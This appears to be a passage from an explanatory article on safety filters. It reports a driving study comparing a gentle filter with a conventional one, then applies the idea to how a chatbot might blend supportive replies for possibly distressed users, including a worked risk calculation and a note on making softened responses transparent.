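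V(x) measures how far from failure the car can stay if it takes the best available actions from state x, and Q(x, u) is the same measure if it takes action u first. The researchers used γ = 0.7, so one action could reduce the remaining safety margin by at most 30%.

The gentler filter intervened more often than the conventional one (30.3% of driving time versus 19.7%), but it changed the driver's controls less on average (0.184 versus 0.305). It was at least as safe, and drivers reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction. They were also more satisfied than people who drove without a filter, and did not report significantly less control. Counting only interventions would have made the filter that drivers preferred look more intrusive.

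Drivers may have come to rely on the filters. Once the filters were off, average lap times got worse in both assisted groups and improved in the unassisted group, though these differences were not statistically significant.

Replies have no natural measure of distance, as steering angles do, but a chatbot can still give a reply between its two extremes. Suppose the running example included a blended reply, which answers the question and adds one sentence asking how the user is. Suppose also that it harms 4% of distressed users and leaves 76% of them distressed, and that 3.5% of steady users become distressed after it. The risk of a blended reply followed by a supportive one is then about 0.0004 + 0.047p, which stays within 1% up to p = 0.20. With the 0.05 margin, the limit is 0.15. New users, at p = 0.05, could therefore get the blended reply instead of the full supportive one. After a flagged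 message, at p = 0.30, the chatbot would still have to give the full supportive reply.

A gentle response can backfire if it hides what the system is doing. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them. She found softer ones "camouflaged" because they were worked into paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and she felt that they spoiled the voice she had come to rely on. The racing filter avoided this problem by showing an arrow on the screen for every correction it made. A chatbot could similarly tell the user that it is being more careful and why, and ask whether it has misunderstood.
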